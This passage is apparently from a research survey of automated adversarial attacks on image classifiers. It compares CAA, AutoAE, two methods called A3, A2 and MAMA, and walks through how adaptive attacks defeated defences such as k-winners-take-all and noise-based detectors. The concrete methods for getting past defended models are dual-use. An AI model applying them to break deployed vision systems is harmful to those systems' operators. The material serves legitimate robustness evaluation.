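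The most dramatic result involves attacks without a norm limit. On Bird-or-Bicycle, a two-class benchmark from a contest on such attacks, the two leading defences kept nearly 100% accuracy against image corruptions, rotations and SPSA when each attack ran alone. A policy that applied artificial fog twice and then ran SPSA brought both defences close to zero. Here CAA has no overall budget and does not re-project, so the combined change can be larger than any single attack in the contest could make. The defences' robustness to single attacks did not extend to combined changes, but the result does not show how much of the drop came from choosing a good sequence and how much from changing the image more.

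### What the search costs and what it saves

Mao and colleagues describe CAA as six times faster than AutoAttack, counting 800 gradient evaluations per image for their policy and 4,850 for AutoAttack. The 800 is consistent with nine targets for each MultiTargeted step: (50 + 25) × 9 + 125 = 800. AutoAttack's figure is harder to reconstruct. Its gradient-based components run for at most 1,900 iterations per image, and if only these count, the speedup is closer to a factor of two.

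The search itself took three GPU-days. Sun and colleagues report that AutoAttack took 91 minutes on 500 CIFAR-10 images with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so a full test set of 10,000 images would take about 30 hours. A sixfold speed-up would save 25 hours per model, which would make up for the search time after roughly three models. For a single model, running AutoAttack takes less GPU time. Sun and colleagues also put CAA's search at 20 GPU-days on their own hardware, and making up for that would take about 19 models.

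The calculation favours CAA only if one policy works on many models, which is mostly true for adversarially trained models. Mao and colleagues applied the ResNet-50's policy to three other architectures on CIFAR-10 and to ResNet-50s trained on three other datasets, and it always beat AutoAttack, by 0.19 to 0.45 points. New searches improved on it by at most 0.17 points, and the new search on DenseNet returned the same policy.

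### Sequence length, search method and ensembles

Mao and colleagues varied the parts of CAA one at a time to see how much each contributes. Policies with more attacks were stronger, but the additional attacks soon became trivial. For example, the best policy of length five ends with 25 steps of PGD at a magnitude of 2/255 and a single FGSM step at 1/255. Policy length mattered least under ℓ2 budgets and most without a norm limit.

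They also compared NSGA-II with three other search methods on the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

| Search method | Robust accuracy under the best policy | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, 100 policies | 52.09% | 8 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.44% | 5 GPU-days |
| Bayesian optimisation | 50.02% | 5 GPU-days |
| NSGA-II | 49.18% | 3 GPU-days |

Random search had far less time than the others, so its result is weak evidence of how it would do with the same budget. MultiTargeted, the best single attack in the pool, gave 50.12% on its own. Two of the four methods therefore found sequences weaker than the best single attack, and Bayesian optimisation improved on it by only a tenth of a point.

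CAA is based on the idea that attacks are stronger in sequence than side by side. Mao and colleagues tested this by searching for the best ensemble of independent attacks from the same pool. The resulting ensemble of MultiTargeted, PGD and CW left an accuracy of 49.58%, compared with 49.18% for CAA with the same 800 gradient evaluations. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chaining, though, because CAA's policy uses a second round of MultiTargeted instead of PGD.

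Sun and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They held the attacks fixed and changed only the image from which each one started.

| Defended model | Attacks | All start from the original image | Each starts from the previous output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 | 3 | 27.0%, 303 seconds | 27.0%, 258 seconds |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 4 | 3.6%, 711 seconds | 3.6%, 372 seconds |

Chaining made the attack faster in both cases but no stronger. Some mixed arrangements, in which an attack goes back to an earlier image, did slightly better. For the CIFAR-10 model, the best of 24 arrangements left 3.0%, a difference of three images out of 500. Picking the best of 24 on the same images used to measure it would produce a gap like this even if the arrangement didn't matter.

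### An independent re-test

Sun and colleagues also re-tested CAA against AutoAttack, using 500 CIFAR-10 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Since Mao and colleagues had not released their search code, Sun and colleagues ran both the published policy and their own implementation of the search, with policies of up to four attacks.

| Defence | AutoAttack | CAA, published policy | CAA, repeated search |
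|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 50.8% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Adversarial training that also perturbs the weights | 54.8% | 55.0% | 55.2% |
| MART, which focuses on misclassified examples | 56.6% | 57.2% | 57.0% |
| Feature scattering | 37.2% | 37.6% | 37.2% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 35.4% | 36.4% | 44.0% |
| Manifold regularisation | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.0% |

On five of the six models, the published policy is slightly weaker than AutoAttack, by one to five images. These gaps are too small to show that CAA is the weaker attack. Sun and colleagues report 56.4% for the MART model under their own attack in one table and 57.0% in another, so their results can vary by a few images between runs. They were also promoting a rival method. Still, CAA's small advantage on CIFAR-10 did not reappear, except with manifold regularisation, where both versions of CAA are clearly stronger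 than AutoAttack.

The repeated search did badly on adversarial interpolation, leaving 44.0% accuracy against 36.4% for the published policy. Sun and colleagues argue that NSGA-II easily gets stuck in poor solutions when the options are discrete. Their method adds a local search, which changes one setting of a good policy at a time and keeps any improvement. It also tests early candidates on only 36 images, chosen to cover the full range from low to high loss. This cuts the search to three GPU-days. For the standard adversarially trained model, the method found MultiTargeted with 100 steps followed by a single FGSM step from the original image. This attack left 50.6% accuracy, one image better than AutoAttack, and took 10 minutes instead of 91. MultiTargeted evidently accounts for most of the strength of these searched attacks, much as targeted APGD-DLR does within AutoAttack.

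### AutoAE: building an ensemble automatically

If chaining adds little, a search could look for a better ensemble instead. Liu, Peng and Tang do this with AutoAE, the method they propose in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*. AutoAE starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the attack and step count that break the most additional images per step:

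(images broken with the new attack − images broken without it) / steps of the new attack.

Suppose that, out of 100 images, APGD-CE breaks 40 in 32 steps and MultiTargeted breaks 50 in 63 steps. AutoAE picks APGD-CE first because it breaks more images per step (1.25 against 0.79). Of the 60 images left, MultiTargeted breaks 12 in 63 steps (0.19 per step) and APGD-DLR breaks 5 in 32 steps (0.16 per step), so AutoAE adds MultiTargeted second. AutoAE stops when no attack breaks another image or when the next addition would bring the total above 1,000 steps. If the ensemble then contains the same attack twice, AutoAE drops the shorter run.

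This simple rule comes with a guarantee because ensembles have diminishing returns. An attack can never add more to a large ensemble than to a smaller part of it, since some of the images it breaks may already be broken. Liu, Peng and Tang prove that AutoAE therefore reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible for any ensemble from the same pool in the same number of steps. This bound is loose. If the best ensemble breaks half the images, the guarantee ensures only that AutoAE breaks 32%. It covers only the model and the images used to build the ensemble. The proof depends on the attacks running independently, so it doesn't apply to CAA's sequences, where each attack changes the input of the next.

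Independence also reduces the computation the search needs. The ℓ∞ pool contains five attacks with eight step counts each, so AutoAE can run all 40 combinations once and use the recorded results to work out how every possible ensemble would perform. CAA has to run each new sequence from its first changed attack onward. AutoAE needed about half of CAA's GPU time.

Liu, Peng and Tang built one ensemble for ℓ∞ budgets and one for ℓ2, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and two adversarially trained models. They chose old models, ranked 49th and 14th on their leaderboards, to find out whether the ensembles would work on stronger ones. The ℓ∞ ensemble has four attacks and the ℓ2 ensemble has three. Both include APGD-CE, APGD-DLR and MultiTargeted. They then tested both ensembles unchanged on 45 leading defences from RobustBench as of January 2022.

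AutoAE lowered the best known robust accuracy in 29 of the 45 cases. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the largest improvement over AutoAttack was 0.46 points, and most were below 0.1. On ImageNet, the improvements ranged from 0.18 to 1.44 points. The largest improvement overall was 3.28 points, on an ℓ2 model.

CAA had results for 13 of these defences, with a policy searched separately for each one. It reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack did on seven of them, by at most 0.15 points, matched it on four and did worse on two. AutoAE beat CAA on nine, tied on three and lost on one, with gaps of at most 0.09 points. Overall, a fixed ensemble of independent attacks therefore did at least as well as sequences tailored to each defence, which is more evidence that chaining is not an important source of strength.

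Liu, Peng and Tang report that an ensemble built specifically for the top CIFAR-10 model reduced the model's robust accuracy to 46.3%, compared with 66.53% under their general ensemble. This result also needs independent confirmation, because a 20-point difference is hard to explain when both ensembles draw on the same pool of attacks and stay within 1,000 steps. They suggest that AutoAE benefits from stronger defences to train on, but do not investigate further.

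### Transfer to other models and other defences

Adversarial examples from CAA do not transfer well to models other than the one they were generated on. Liu, Peng and Tang used CAA, AutoAttack and AutoAE to generate examples on each of three defended CIFAR-10 models, then tested them on the other two. In all six pairings, the tested model was most accurate on CAA's examples, scoring 1.2 to 4.1 points higher than on AutoAttack's, and least accurate on AutoAE's.

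CAA can also search directly for policies that transfer, by scoring each policy on how well its examples from a surrogate model fool the target. Mao and colleagues found that this search favours attacks that are weak in the white-box setting. All six resulting policies start with a single FGSM step at 2/255 or 3/255, and none includes MultiTargeted. The policies beat the searched ensemble in five of six pairings, but by at most 0.6 points.

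A policy can transfer to a new model even when its adversarial examples do not, because it can run again with that model's gradients. The evidence for such transfer comes mostly from adversarially trained models, and Mao and colleagues caution that nothing guarantees it across different kinds of defence. They recommend a pool of stronger and more diverse attacks. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) argues that a better pool is not enough, because CAA searches over sequences of attacks but not over the loss function or the way the attack handles the defended network. A defence that masks its gradients may require changes to both.

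## Searching for an attack that fits one defence: A3

An expert designing an adaptive attack usually works out by hand which loss function to use and how to change the network for a particular defence. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, by Yao, Bielik, Tsankov and Vechev, presents Adaptive AutoAttack, or A3, a tool that automates part of this work.

### What experts do by hand

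*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the history of defences as a cycle in which researchers propose a defence and an adaptive attack breaks it. Researchers responded by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. Nearly all defence papers included such a test by 2020, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry examined whether these tests were good enough in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They picked thirteen defences accepted at leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and published their results for all thirteen. For each defence, they read the paper and the code, guessed why the original attacks might have failed, tested the guess and built a new attack. They got around every defence, and the researchers behind twelve of them confirmed the results.

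This work needed no new techniques, and some of it was just tuning. One defence trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes and combines their predictions. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.4% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, against attacks that took only ten small steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%. Taking 50 steps lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%. Three repeats lowered it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a distant misclassified image and follows the decision boundary towards the original, lowered it to 5%, and repeating that attack lowered it to zero.

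A computer could do most of this trial and error. For other defences, the decisive step was understanding how they worked.

### Breaking k-winners-take-all

Tramèr and colleagues tested a version of k-winners-take-all that keeps the largest 10% of activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which activations are kept, so the loss has nearly flat plateaus separated by sudden jumps. They found the problem and a solution in four steps.

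1. They ran PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as in the original evaluation. The loss fluctuated wildly, and PGD seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.
2. They plotted the loss along a random direction and saw the plateaus. Changing the image by less than 0.1% was enough to cross from one to another.
3. They concluded that the gradient describes only the current plateau, and that an attack needs the average slope over a much wider region.
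4. They estimated this slope from 20,000 random perturbations around the image, with a standard deviation equal to the budget of 8/255, and took 100 steps with it.

To see why the wider region helps, suppose a pixel has the value 0.50 and the loss falls slightly on the current plateau as the pixel gets brighter. PGD would darken the pixel. But if the loss is 1.6 at 0.53 and 0.7 at 0.47, the average slope over the wider region is (1.6 − 0.7)/0.06 = 15, so the attack should brighten the pixel instead.

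The paper that introduced the defence claimed 50.0% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained network that used it. The new attack lowered this to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone leaves over 40% on the same architecture, so adding the defence made the network less robust. Tramèr and colleagues explain such cases by arguing that the attack used in training was too weak to find the adversarial examples the network needed to learn from.

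The only black-box attacks in the original evaluation transferred examples from an independently trained copy of the model. Such attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they were unlikely to disprove a claim of 50% robustness.

### Replacing a layer in the backward pass

Some defences add a step that has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues attack these with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the technique they used on thermometer encoding. BPDA runs the real defence when computing the network's output, but replaces it with a smooth function when computing the gradient.

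For example, suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before the network classifies the image. One pixel has the value 0.53.

1. Forward pass: the defence rounds the pixel to 0.5, and the network computes its loss from that.
2. Backward pass through the network: the slope of the loss in the rounded pixel is, say, 2.0.
3. Backward pass through the rounding: its true slope is zero, so ordinary backpropagation gives 2.0 × 0 = 0 and PGD doesn't move. BPDA pretends that the output of the rounding equals its input. That function has a slope of 1, so the gradient is 2.0.
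4. PGD raises the pixel to 0.54, then further. Once it passes 0.55, the rounded value jumps to 0.6 and the network's output changes.

The gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth function in both passes worked far worse or not at all, probably because the attack then computes gradients for an input that the network never receives. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) still applies BPDA to defences that clean an image with a diffusion model, where exact gradients take too much time and memory.

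BPDA alone is not always enough. ME-Net, another of the thirteen defences, randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image. The original evaluation attacked it with BPDA but used only one random set of deletions at each step. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random sets, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). This lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained version from 50% to 32%. A search over combinations of techniques could find this pairing of BPDA with EOT.

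### What A3 can change

Yao and colleagues collected the techniques from existing adaptive attacks and turned them into options for a search.

| Part of the attack | Options |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, CW, NES, APGD, FAB or Square |
| Settings | Numbers of steps and repeats, step size, random starting points, number of random runs for EOT |
| Loss | Cross-entropy, hinge, DLR, L1 or logit matching, computed from logits or probabilities, with or without a target class |
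| Network | Remove a layer, or replace it in the backward pass |

NES estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at random nearby points, and Yao and colleagues identify it as the attack that broke k-winners-take-all. DeepFool, like FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The hinge loss is the CW difference between the scores of the highest-scoring wrong class and the correct class. The L1 loss only lowers the correct class's score, and logit matching moves the scores toward those of a real image from another class.

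A3 can remove any layer whose input and output have the same size. For the backward pass, it can replace a layer with the identity function or with a network of one or two convolutional layers that it trains to imitate the original layer. It then attacks the modified network, but counts an adversarial example only if the example also fools the original network.

The attacks run independently, and A3 keeps the first success for each image, so the result is an ensemble like AutoAttack rather than a chain like CAA.

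### The search and its time budget

A3 chooses the network changes first, then adds attacks one at a time.

1. It runs APGD-CE with every possible replacement in the backward pass, then with every possible layer removal, and keeps the changes that help most.
2. It draws 100 images and tests 64 attack configurations on them. A statistical model uses the results so far to propose the next configuration.
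3. It keeps the best 16 configurations and tests them on 200 images, then tests the best four on 400. The winner joins the ensemble.
4. It sets aside the images that the ensemble already breaks and repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has three attacks.

Each attack has a time limit of 0.5 to 3 seconds per image, depending on the size of the model. A configuration that exceeds the limit gets the worst possible score.

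This limit also bounds how long the search takes. Choosing one attack takes 64 × 100 + 16 × 200 + 4 × 400 = 11,200 runs on single images, so choosing three takes 33,600. Running the finished ensemble on 10,000 test images takes at most 30,000. Yao and colleagues give a slightly looser bound of 4/3 of the time allowed for the final attack.

The final attack often finishes well within its limit, so the search takes up most of the total time. On one leading adversarially trained model, A3's search took 761 minutes and its attack took 226, for a total of 987, while AutoAttack took 818. Yao and colleagues describe A3's attacks as typically twice as fast as AutoAttack where the two are about equally strong, but that comparison leaves out the search. With the search included, A3 took longer on all 24 models. A3 also has to search from scratch for each defence, whereas CAA can reuse one search across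 many models.

### Results on 24 defences

Yao and colleagues tested A3 on 24 CIFAR-10 models, nine at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and the others at about 8/255. They added BPDA to AutoAttack to handle layers without gradients, and used AutoAttack's randomised version where appropriate. If a defence included a detector that rejects suspicious images, an attack counted as successful only if the detector accepted the image.

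A3 found 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten models. On the other 14, the robust accuracy measured with A3 ranged from 0.68 points lower to 0.37 points higher than with AutoAttack. The table shows the ten models with large gains.

| Defence | Budget | AutoAttack | A3, standard settings | A3, larger allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-calibrated training, with a detector | 0.03 | 77.64% | 39.54% | 26.87% |
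| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 4/255 | 64.91% | 63.56% | 17.70% |
| Input transformations | 4/255 | 22.30% | 12.14% | – |
| JEM with JPEG compression and a reverse sigmoid | 8/255 | 15.27% | 5.24% | – |
| JEM with random rotation | 8/255 | 22.29% | 13.45% | – |
| k-winners-take-all | 4/255 | 19.82% | 11.11% | – |
| Adversarial training with random rotation | 8/255 | 49.53% | 41.99% | – |
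| Detector using noise and distance to the boundary | 8/255 | 6.25% | 3.07% | – |
| Detector trained on adversarial examples | 4/255 | 6.17% | 3.04% | – |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 5.40% | 2.31% | – |

The two largest gains needed more computation than the standard settings allow. The gain in the first row took eight attacks instead of three, and the gain in the second took 30 seconds per image. With standard settings, A3 gained at least three points on nine models, and the largest gain was 38.1 points.

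A3 improved on AutoAttack by at most 0.08 points on the five models from RobustBench, which use variants of adversarial training. Three runs of A3 on one of these models gave 60.43%, 60.04% and 60.01%, against 60.04% for AutoAttack, so a gain of 0.08 is within the variation between runs. Yao and colleagues note that the attacks A3 found for these models are all variations of APGD, and that the search can't go beyond the techniques it starts with.

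### Where the large gains came from

**Losses that suit a detector.** The first defence in the table rejects images that the network classifies with low confidence, so an attack has to make the network confident in a wrong class. A3 chose Square with the DLR loss and APGD with the hinge loss on probabilities. Because A3 doesn't cap the hinge loss, APGD keeps raising the network's confidence in the wrong class after the image is misclassified. The defence's designers had written an adaptive attack with a similar objective, which left 36.9% robust accuracy, or 31.6% when combined with black-box attacks. A3's eight attacks did better. But AutoAttack's 77.64% is a weak baseline because, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, AutoAttack can't be directly applied to many defences that detect adversarial examples.

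**More time for a slow attack.** The 47-point gain on k-winners-take-all came from a single attack, NES, which was too slow for the standard time limit. With the limit raised to 30 seconds per image, the attack took 38 hours, compared with under three hours for AutoAttack, and the search took another 26 hours. Tramèr and colleagues had worked out from the plateaus that this kind of attack should succeed. A3 could find it without that insight, but only with the longer time limit.

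For the version of JEM in the table, Yao and colleagues added JPEG compression at the input and a reverse sigmoid, a layer that distorts the output scores to hide the gradient. A3 removed both layers before computing its attack, and removing the reverse sigmoid helped most. Accuracy fell to 5.24%, almost the same as the 5.16% that A3 measured for JEM without the extra layers, so the added defences gave almost no real protection.

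A3 gained about eight points on each of the two models defended by random rotation, using different losses and settings that needed more computation. Its attacks took 1.8 and 3.3 times as long as AutoAttack on these models, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

The best replacement for a layer in the backward pass depends on the layer. Yao and colleagues compared the three options using 50 iterations of APGD-CE. The table shows robust accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

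| Replacement | Thermometer encoding | JPEG compression with a reverse sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Identity function | 18.5% | 9.6% |
| One convolutional layer | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| Two convolutional layers | 3.7% | 14.9% |

Thermometer encoding turns the image into a very different representation, so a network trained to imitate it works much better than the identity function. JPEG compression returns an image close to the original, so the identity function is already a good approximation. Yao and colleagues suggest that the learned replacements do worse for JPEG compression because they overfit to limited training data.

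The choice of options seems to matter more than the search method. With tuned settings, the best of four standard attacks was 5.5 points stronger on average than the best with default settings. Restricting the choice of losses weakened the resulting attack by about three points. Replacing the statistical model with random search weakened it by only 1.3 points on average, and Yao and colleagues consider random search competitive. They also made the search space four times larger by adding useless attacks and losses, which weakened the final attack by about a third of a point. Increasing the number of trials by half made up for this.

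### What A3 cannot invent

Several defences in this test are poor evidence that A3 can handle new ideas, because experts had already broken them and the search space contains the techniques they used. Yao and colleagues therefore compared A3 with three handmade attacks that were missing from its search space. One was the attack on the confidence-based detector, which A3 beat with a larger allowance. For another, they removed NES from the search space and ran A3 on adversarially trained k-winners-take-all at 8/255. A3 found a combination of Square attacks that left 2.31%, compared with 0.16% for the handmade attack. (AutoAttack already left only 5.40% on this model, against 64.91% at 4/255, so the two networks probably differ in more than the budget.)

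The remaining comparison involves a detector with two tests. It rejects an image if random noise changes the prediction too much, which catches adversarial examples very close to the decision boundary. It also rejects an image if an attack needs too many steps to change the prediction, which catches examples very far from the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues saw that they needed a point in between. They first made an adversarial example x′ that the network misclassifies with high confidence, then mixed it with the original image x:

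x_α = αx′ + (1 − α)x.

They searched for α by repeatedly halving the interval. If the detector flagged the mixture as too far from the boundary, they moved it closer, and if the detector flagged it as too sensitive to noise, they moved it back. This reduced accuracy to 0% without the detector rejecting any of the images. A3 had no such procedure, but it found that PGD with the L1 loss reduced accuracy to 3.07%. The L1 loss is normally weak, which helped here because it doesn't produce the overconfident predictions that the detector flags.

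A3 can therefore sometimes find another way to break a defence when the handmade attack is missing. Tramèr and colleagues argue, however, that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust, and that no automated tool will ever evaluate defences comprehensively. This objection applies to A3 too, because its search space is fixed in advance. Yao and colleagues claim to automate only part of the process. They describe finding truly new attacks as a highly creative task that fully automated techniques could not do in 2021, before researchers tested language-model agents that write attacks.

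### A different method with the same name

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) also use the abbreviation A3 in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*. Their method runs PGD repeatedly and adapts where each run starts and which images it attacks. It doesn't search over algorithms, losses or changes to the network.

To choose a starting point, the method gives each class a weight and changes the image to raise the weighted sum of the class scores. In the first run, the weights are random numbers between −1 and 1. The weights that led to successful attacks then determine the range used for each class in later runs. Suppose the weights for the correct class were −0.6, −0.3 and 0.2 in three successful attacks. Their sum is negative, so later runs draw this weight from between −0.5 and 0.1, which usually lowers the correct class's score. On some defended models,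 the successful starting points instead raised that score, which Liu, Cheng and colleagues see as a possible sign of gradient masking.

The method also stops attacking images on which it seems unlikely to succeed. Before each new run, it ranks the images by loss and drops those with the lowest loss. The share it drops grows from run to run, and the remaining images get more iterations. Dropped images still count as correctly classified, so the measured robust accuracy remains an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

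Liu, Cheng and colleagues tested their method on nearly 50 defended models without adjusting any settings. They report lower robust accuracy than existing methods in every case, with about a tenth of the iterations on average. The method placed first among 1,681 teams in a 2021 competition on white-box attacks. Yao and colleagues' tool helps most with unusual defences, where the attack needs a different loss or a modified network. Liu, Cheng and colleagues instead improve a single attack by learning from its earlier runs on the same model.

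## Combining attacks inside each step: A2, MAMA and mixed losses

AutoAttack, CAA and A3 all run each base attack to the end before using its output. So does DASH, by Nafi and colleagues, which averages the finished images. An attack can instead combine methods within each step, by mixing update directions, step sizes or losses, and then continue the search from the mixed result.

Averaging finished images and averaging gradients can give very different results. Take an image with two pixels, (0.50, 0.50), a budget of 0.03 per pixel, and two losses whose gradients are (2, −1) and (−1, 3) everywhere nearby. PGD on the first loss ends at (0.53, 0.47), and PGD on the second ends at (0.47, 0.53). The average of these two images is (0.50, 0.50), the original image. The average of the gradients is (0.5, 1), so PGD on the mixed loss ends at (0.53, 0.53). This raises both losses, but each by less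 than PGD on that loss alone would.

Mixing inside the step also lets the next step correct a bad mixture, because the attack computes a new gradient at the mixed image. Mixing losses takes only one backward pass per step, whereas mixing finished images requires running every base attack in full. But the attacks have to share one loop, which is a problem for attacks such as Square that have no gradient to contribute.

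All the methods in the table below project the image back into the norm budget after each step. DASH instead limits the visible change through an SSIM term in its meta-loss.

| Method | What it works on | What it learns, and from what |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | Update directions and step sizes | How to choose them, from images and the model under attack |
| MAMA | The gradients of successive steps | An update rule, from images and several defences |
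| MOS-Attack | Eight losses at once | No weights |
| Hybrid APGD | Cross-entropy and DLR in turn | No weights |

### How A2 builds a step

*A2* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) introduces an attack for use inside adversarial training. Such an attack runs on every batch of training images, so it has to use little compute.

At each of a fixed number of steps, A2 picks one of seven update directions: the signed gradient, the gradient itself, either of these with momentum, two kinds of random noise, or no change. It also sets a step size by combining five values, from η down to η/10,000. PGD is the special case that uses the signed gradient and the same step size at every step. Ten steps allow 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, sequences of directions, too many to test one by one.

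A2 therefore learns to score the options. At each step it computes the gradient ∇ of the loss at the current image and gives option o the score

e_o = (∇W_q)ᵀ W_o.

Here W_q is a learned matrix that turns the gradient into a shorter vector, the query, and W_o is a learned vector for the option. The score is high when the two vectors point the same way. Language models use the same attention mechanism. Because the score depends on the gradient, A2 can attack two images differently with the same learned parameters, whereas DASH applies the same learned weights to every image.

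Step sizes are numbers, so A2 can average them. The weight of step size s is

γ_s = exp(e_s/τ) / Σ exp(e_s′/τ),

where the sum runs over all five step sizes and τ, the temperature, is 0.1. To see why the temperature matters, suppose that without it A2 gave a weight of 0.7 to a step of 0.01η and 0.3 to a step of η. The average would be 0.307η, so the large step would dominate although A2 preferred the small one. A temperature of 0.1 raises the odds to the tenth power, from 7:3 to about 4,800:1, and the average falls to 0.0102η.

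A2 samples one direction, with probabilities given by a softmax of the scores, rather than averaging the directions. Xu and colleagues argue that picking one is more robust and easier to interpret, and that mixing all seven would take seven times the memory. But a tiny change in a score usually leaves the sampled direction the same, so the slope of the loss with respect to that score is zero and gradient descent cannot improve the score.

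The solution is a reparameterisation called Gumbel-softmax. A2 draws a random number κ_o for each direction from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and computes

γ_o = exp((e_o + κ_o)/τ) / Σ exp((e_o′ + κ_o′)/τ).

Suppose two directions have scores of 1.0 and 0.5, and the random numbers added to them are 0.2 and 1.1. The sums are 1.2 and 1.6. With a temperature of 0.1, the weights are 0.02 and 0.98, so the second direction almost completely determines the step. Over many draws, each direction gets the larger weight at a rate that matches its softmax probability. The weights vary smoothly with the scores, so gradients can pass through them.

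The update is then

xₖ = Π( xₖ₋₁ + s · d ),

where s is the averaged step size and d is the chosen direction. A2 first scales every direction to the same length as the signed gradient. Otherwise one step size could not suit them all, since the entries of a raw gradient are around 0.001 and those of a signed gradient are 1 or −1.

### Twenty steps of A2 against a hundred of PGD

Xu and colleagues first tested A2 as an attack on finished models, training it separately against each one. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, averaged over five runs. AWP is adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights.

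| Defended model | PGD, 20 steps | A2, 20 steps, η = 2/255 | A2, 20 steps, η = 8/255 | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 53.76% | 53.52% | 53.24% | 53.28% |
| TRADES with AWP | 59.64% | 59.38% | 59.34% | 59.49% |
| MART with AWP | 59.52% | 59.42% | 59.25% | 59.29% |
| Extra unlabelled images with AWP | 64.14% | 64.02% | 63.97% | 64.03% |

With the larger η, 20 steps of A2 beat 100 steps of PGD on all four models, by 0.04 to 0.15 points. With η at 2/255, PGD's step size, A2 beats PGD on only two. Some of A2's advantage may therefore come from having larger steps available. A comparison with APGD, which also starts with large steps and shrinks them, but without learning anything, would have helped to settle this.

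A2 with 20 steps is faster than PGD with 100 steps, but A2 has to be trained first. On a WideResNet-34, 20 steps took 303 seconds with A2 and 288 with PGD, so 100 steps of PGD would take about 24 minutes. A2 needs 10 to 20 epochs of training before its attacks become stable. If one epoch takes about as long as one attack, the training takes 50 to 100 minutes, so PGD with 100 steps is probably faster for testing a single finished model.

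Changing the loss lowers robust accuracy much more than adding A2 does. Under the 20-step attack, switching from cross-entropy to the CW loss lowered it by 2.3 to 3.8 points on the same four models, and adding A2 to the CW attack lowered it by another 0.09 to 0.63 points. A2's search space doesn't include the loss, though Xu and colleagues planned to add it.

### Adversarial training with A2

During adversarial training, A2 doesn't need a separate training phase. After each update of the network's weights, it takes one gradient step to raise the network's loss:

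α ← α + ξ ∇_α E[ L(x + δ_α, y) ],

where α stands for all of A2's parameters, δ_α for the change it makes to the image, and ξ for the learning rate. With AWP on a WideResNet-34, this lengthened an epoch from 920 to 970 seconds.

The table shows CIFAR-10 results for networks of this type, tested with AutoAttack at 8/255. The "before" figures come from models trained with the usual attack.

| Training method | Clean accuracy, before → with A2 | Robust accuracy, before → with A2 |
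|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.30% → 84.54% | 47.04% → 48.36% |
| TRADES | 84.65% → 85.54% | 53.08% → 55.03% |
| MART | 84.17% → 84.53% | 51.10% → 52.38% |
| AWP | 85.57% → 87.54% | 54.04% → 54.86% |

The gains of 0.8 to 2.0 points are larger than A2's advantage over PGD as an attack. AutoAttack is a good test of these gains because it shares little with A2 and would probably reveal whether a model had only learned to mask its gradients.

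However, the baseline in the first row is doubtful. Croce and Hein list 47.04% as the original paper's claim for standard adversarial training, but they measured 44.04% with AutoAttack. The baseline's clean accuracy also matches the 87.3% published by Mądry and colleagues. Xu and colleagues may therefore have taken the baseline from older published figures instead of training and attacking a network themselves.

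Gains also varied with the dataset. On a smaller network under 20-step PGD, A2 raised the best robust accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.3 to 3.4 points on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. By the end of training, A2's last attack step on CIFAR-10 was most often a signed gradient with momentum. On SVHN, it stopped using that option and most often used momentum without the sign.

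### MAMA: learning the update rule

A2 chooses among update rules that people designed. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021), or MAMA, instead trains a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, to produce the update itself. The name refers to meta-learning, and MAMA doesn't select or mix base attacks. One step is

(gₜ, hₜ₊₁) = m_φ(∇ₜ, hₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α gₜ ).

The network m_φ receives the current gradient ∇ₜ and its memory hₜ, and returns an update direction gₜ and a new memory. PGD would use the sign of ∇ₜ as the direction. The memory lets the network respond to how the gradient has changed, for example by damping the update to a pixel whose gradient keeps switching sign. The projection Π enforces the norm budget as usual.

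Training adjusts the parameters φ so that the updates raise the defended classifiers' loss. It also uses PGD as a prior, so the network doesn't have to learn a good rule from scratch.

A rule trained on a few defences may work only on those. MAMA is meant to prevent this by simulating the move to a new defence during training.

1. Meta-train: MAMA takes a trial gradient step on φ to improve the attack on three of them.
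2. Meta-test: it runs the attack with the trial parameters on the fourth.
3. It then updates the original φ so that the attack does well in both parts.

This penalises a change that helps against the three defences but hurts against the fourth. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* then tests the trained network on defences it didn't see in training, and reports that the learned rule still improves on hand-designed ones. This is a stronger test than A2's, since A2 trained against every model it attacked. One version of the method, BMA, trained on CIFAR-10 test images, so its scores on that test set may be too favourable.

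MAMA's reach across defences has a limit, because the network's input is still the gradient, which a defence can mask.

### MOS-Attack: eight losses at once

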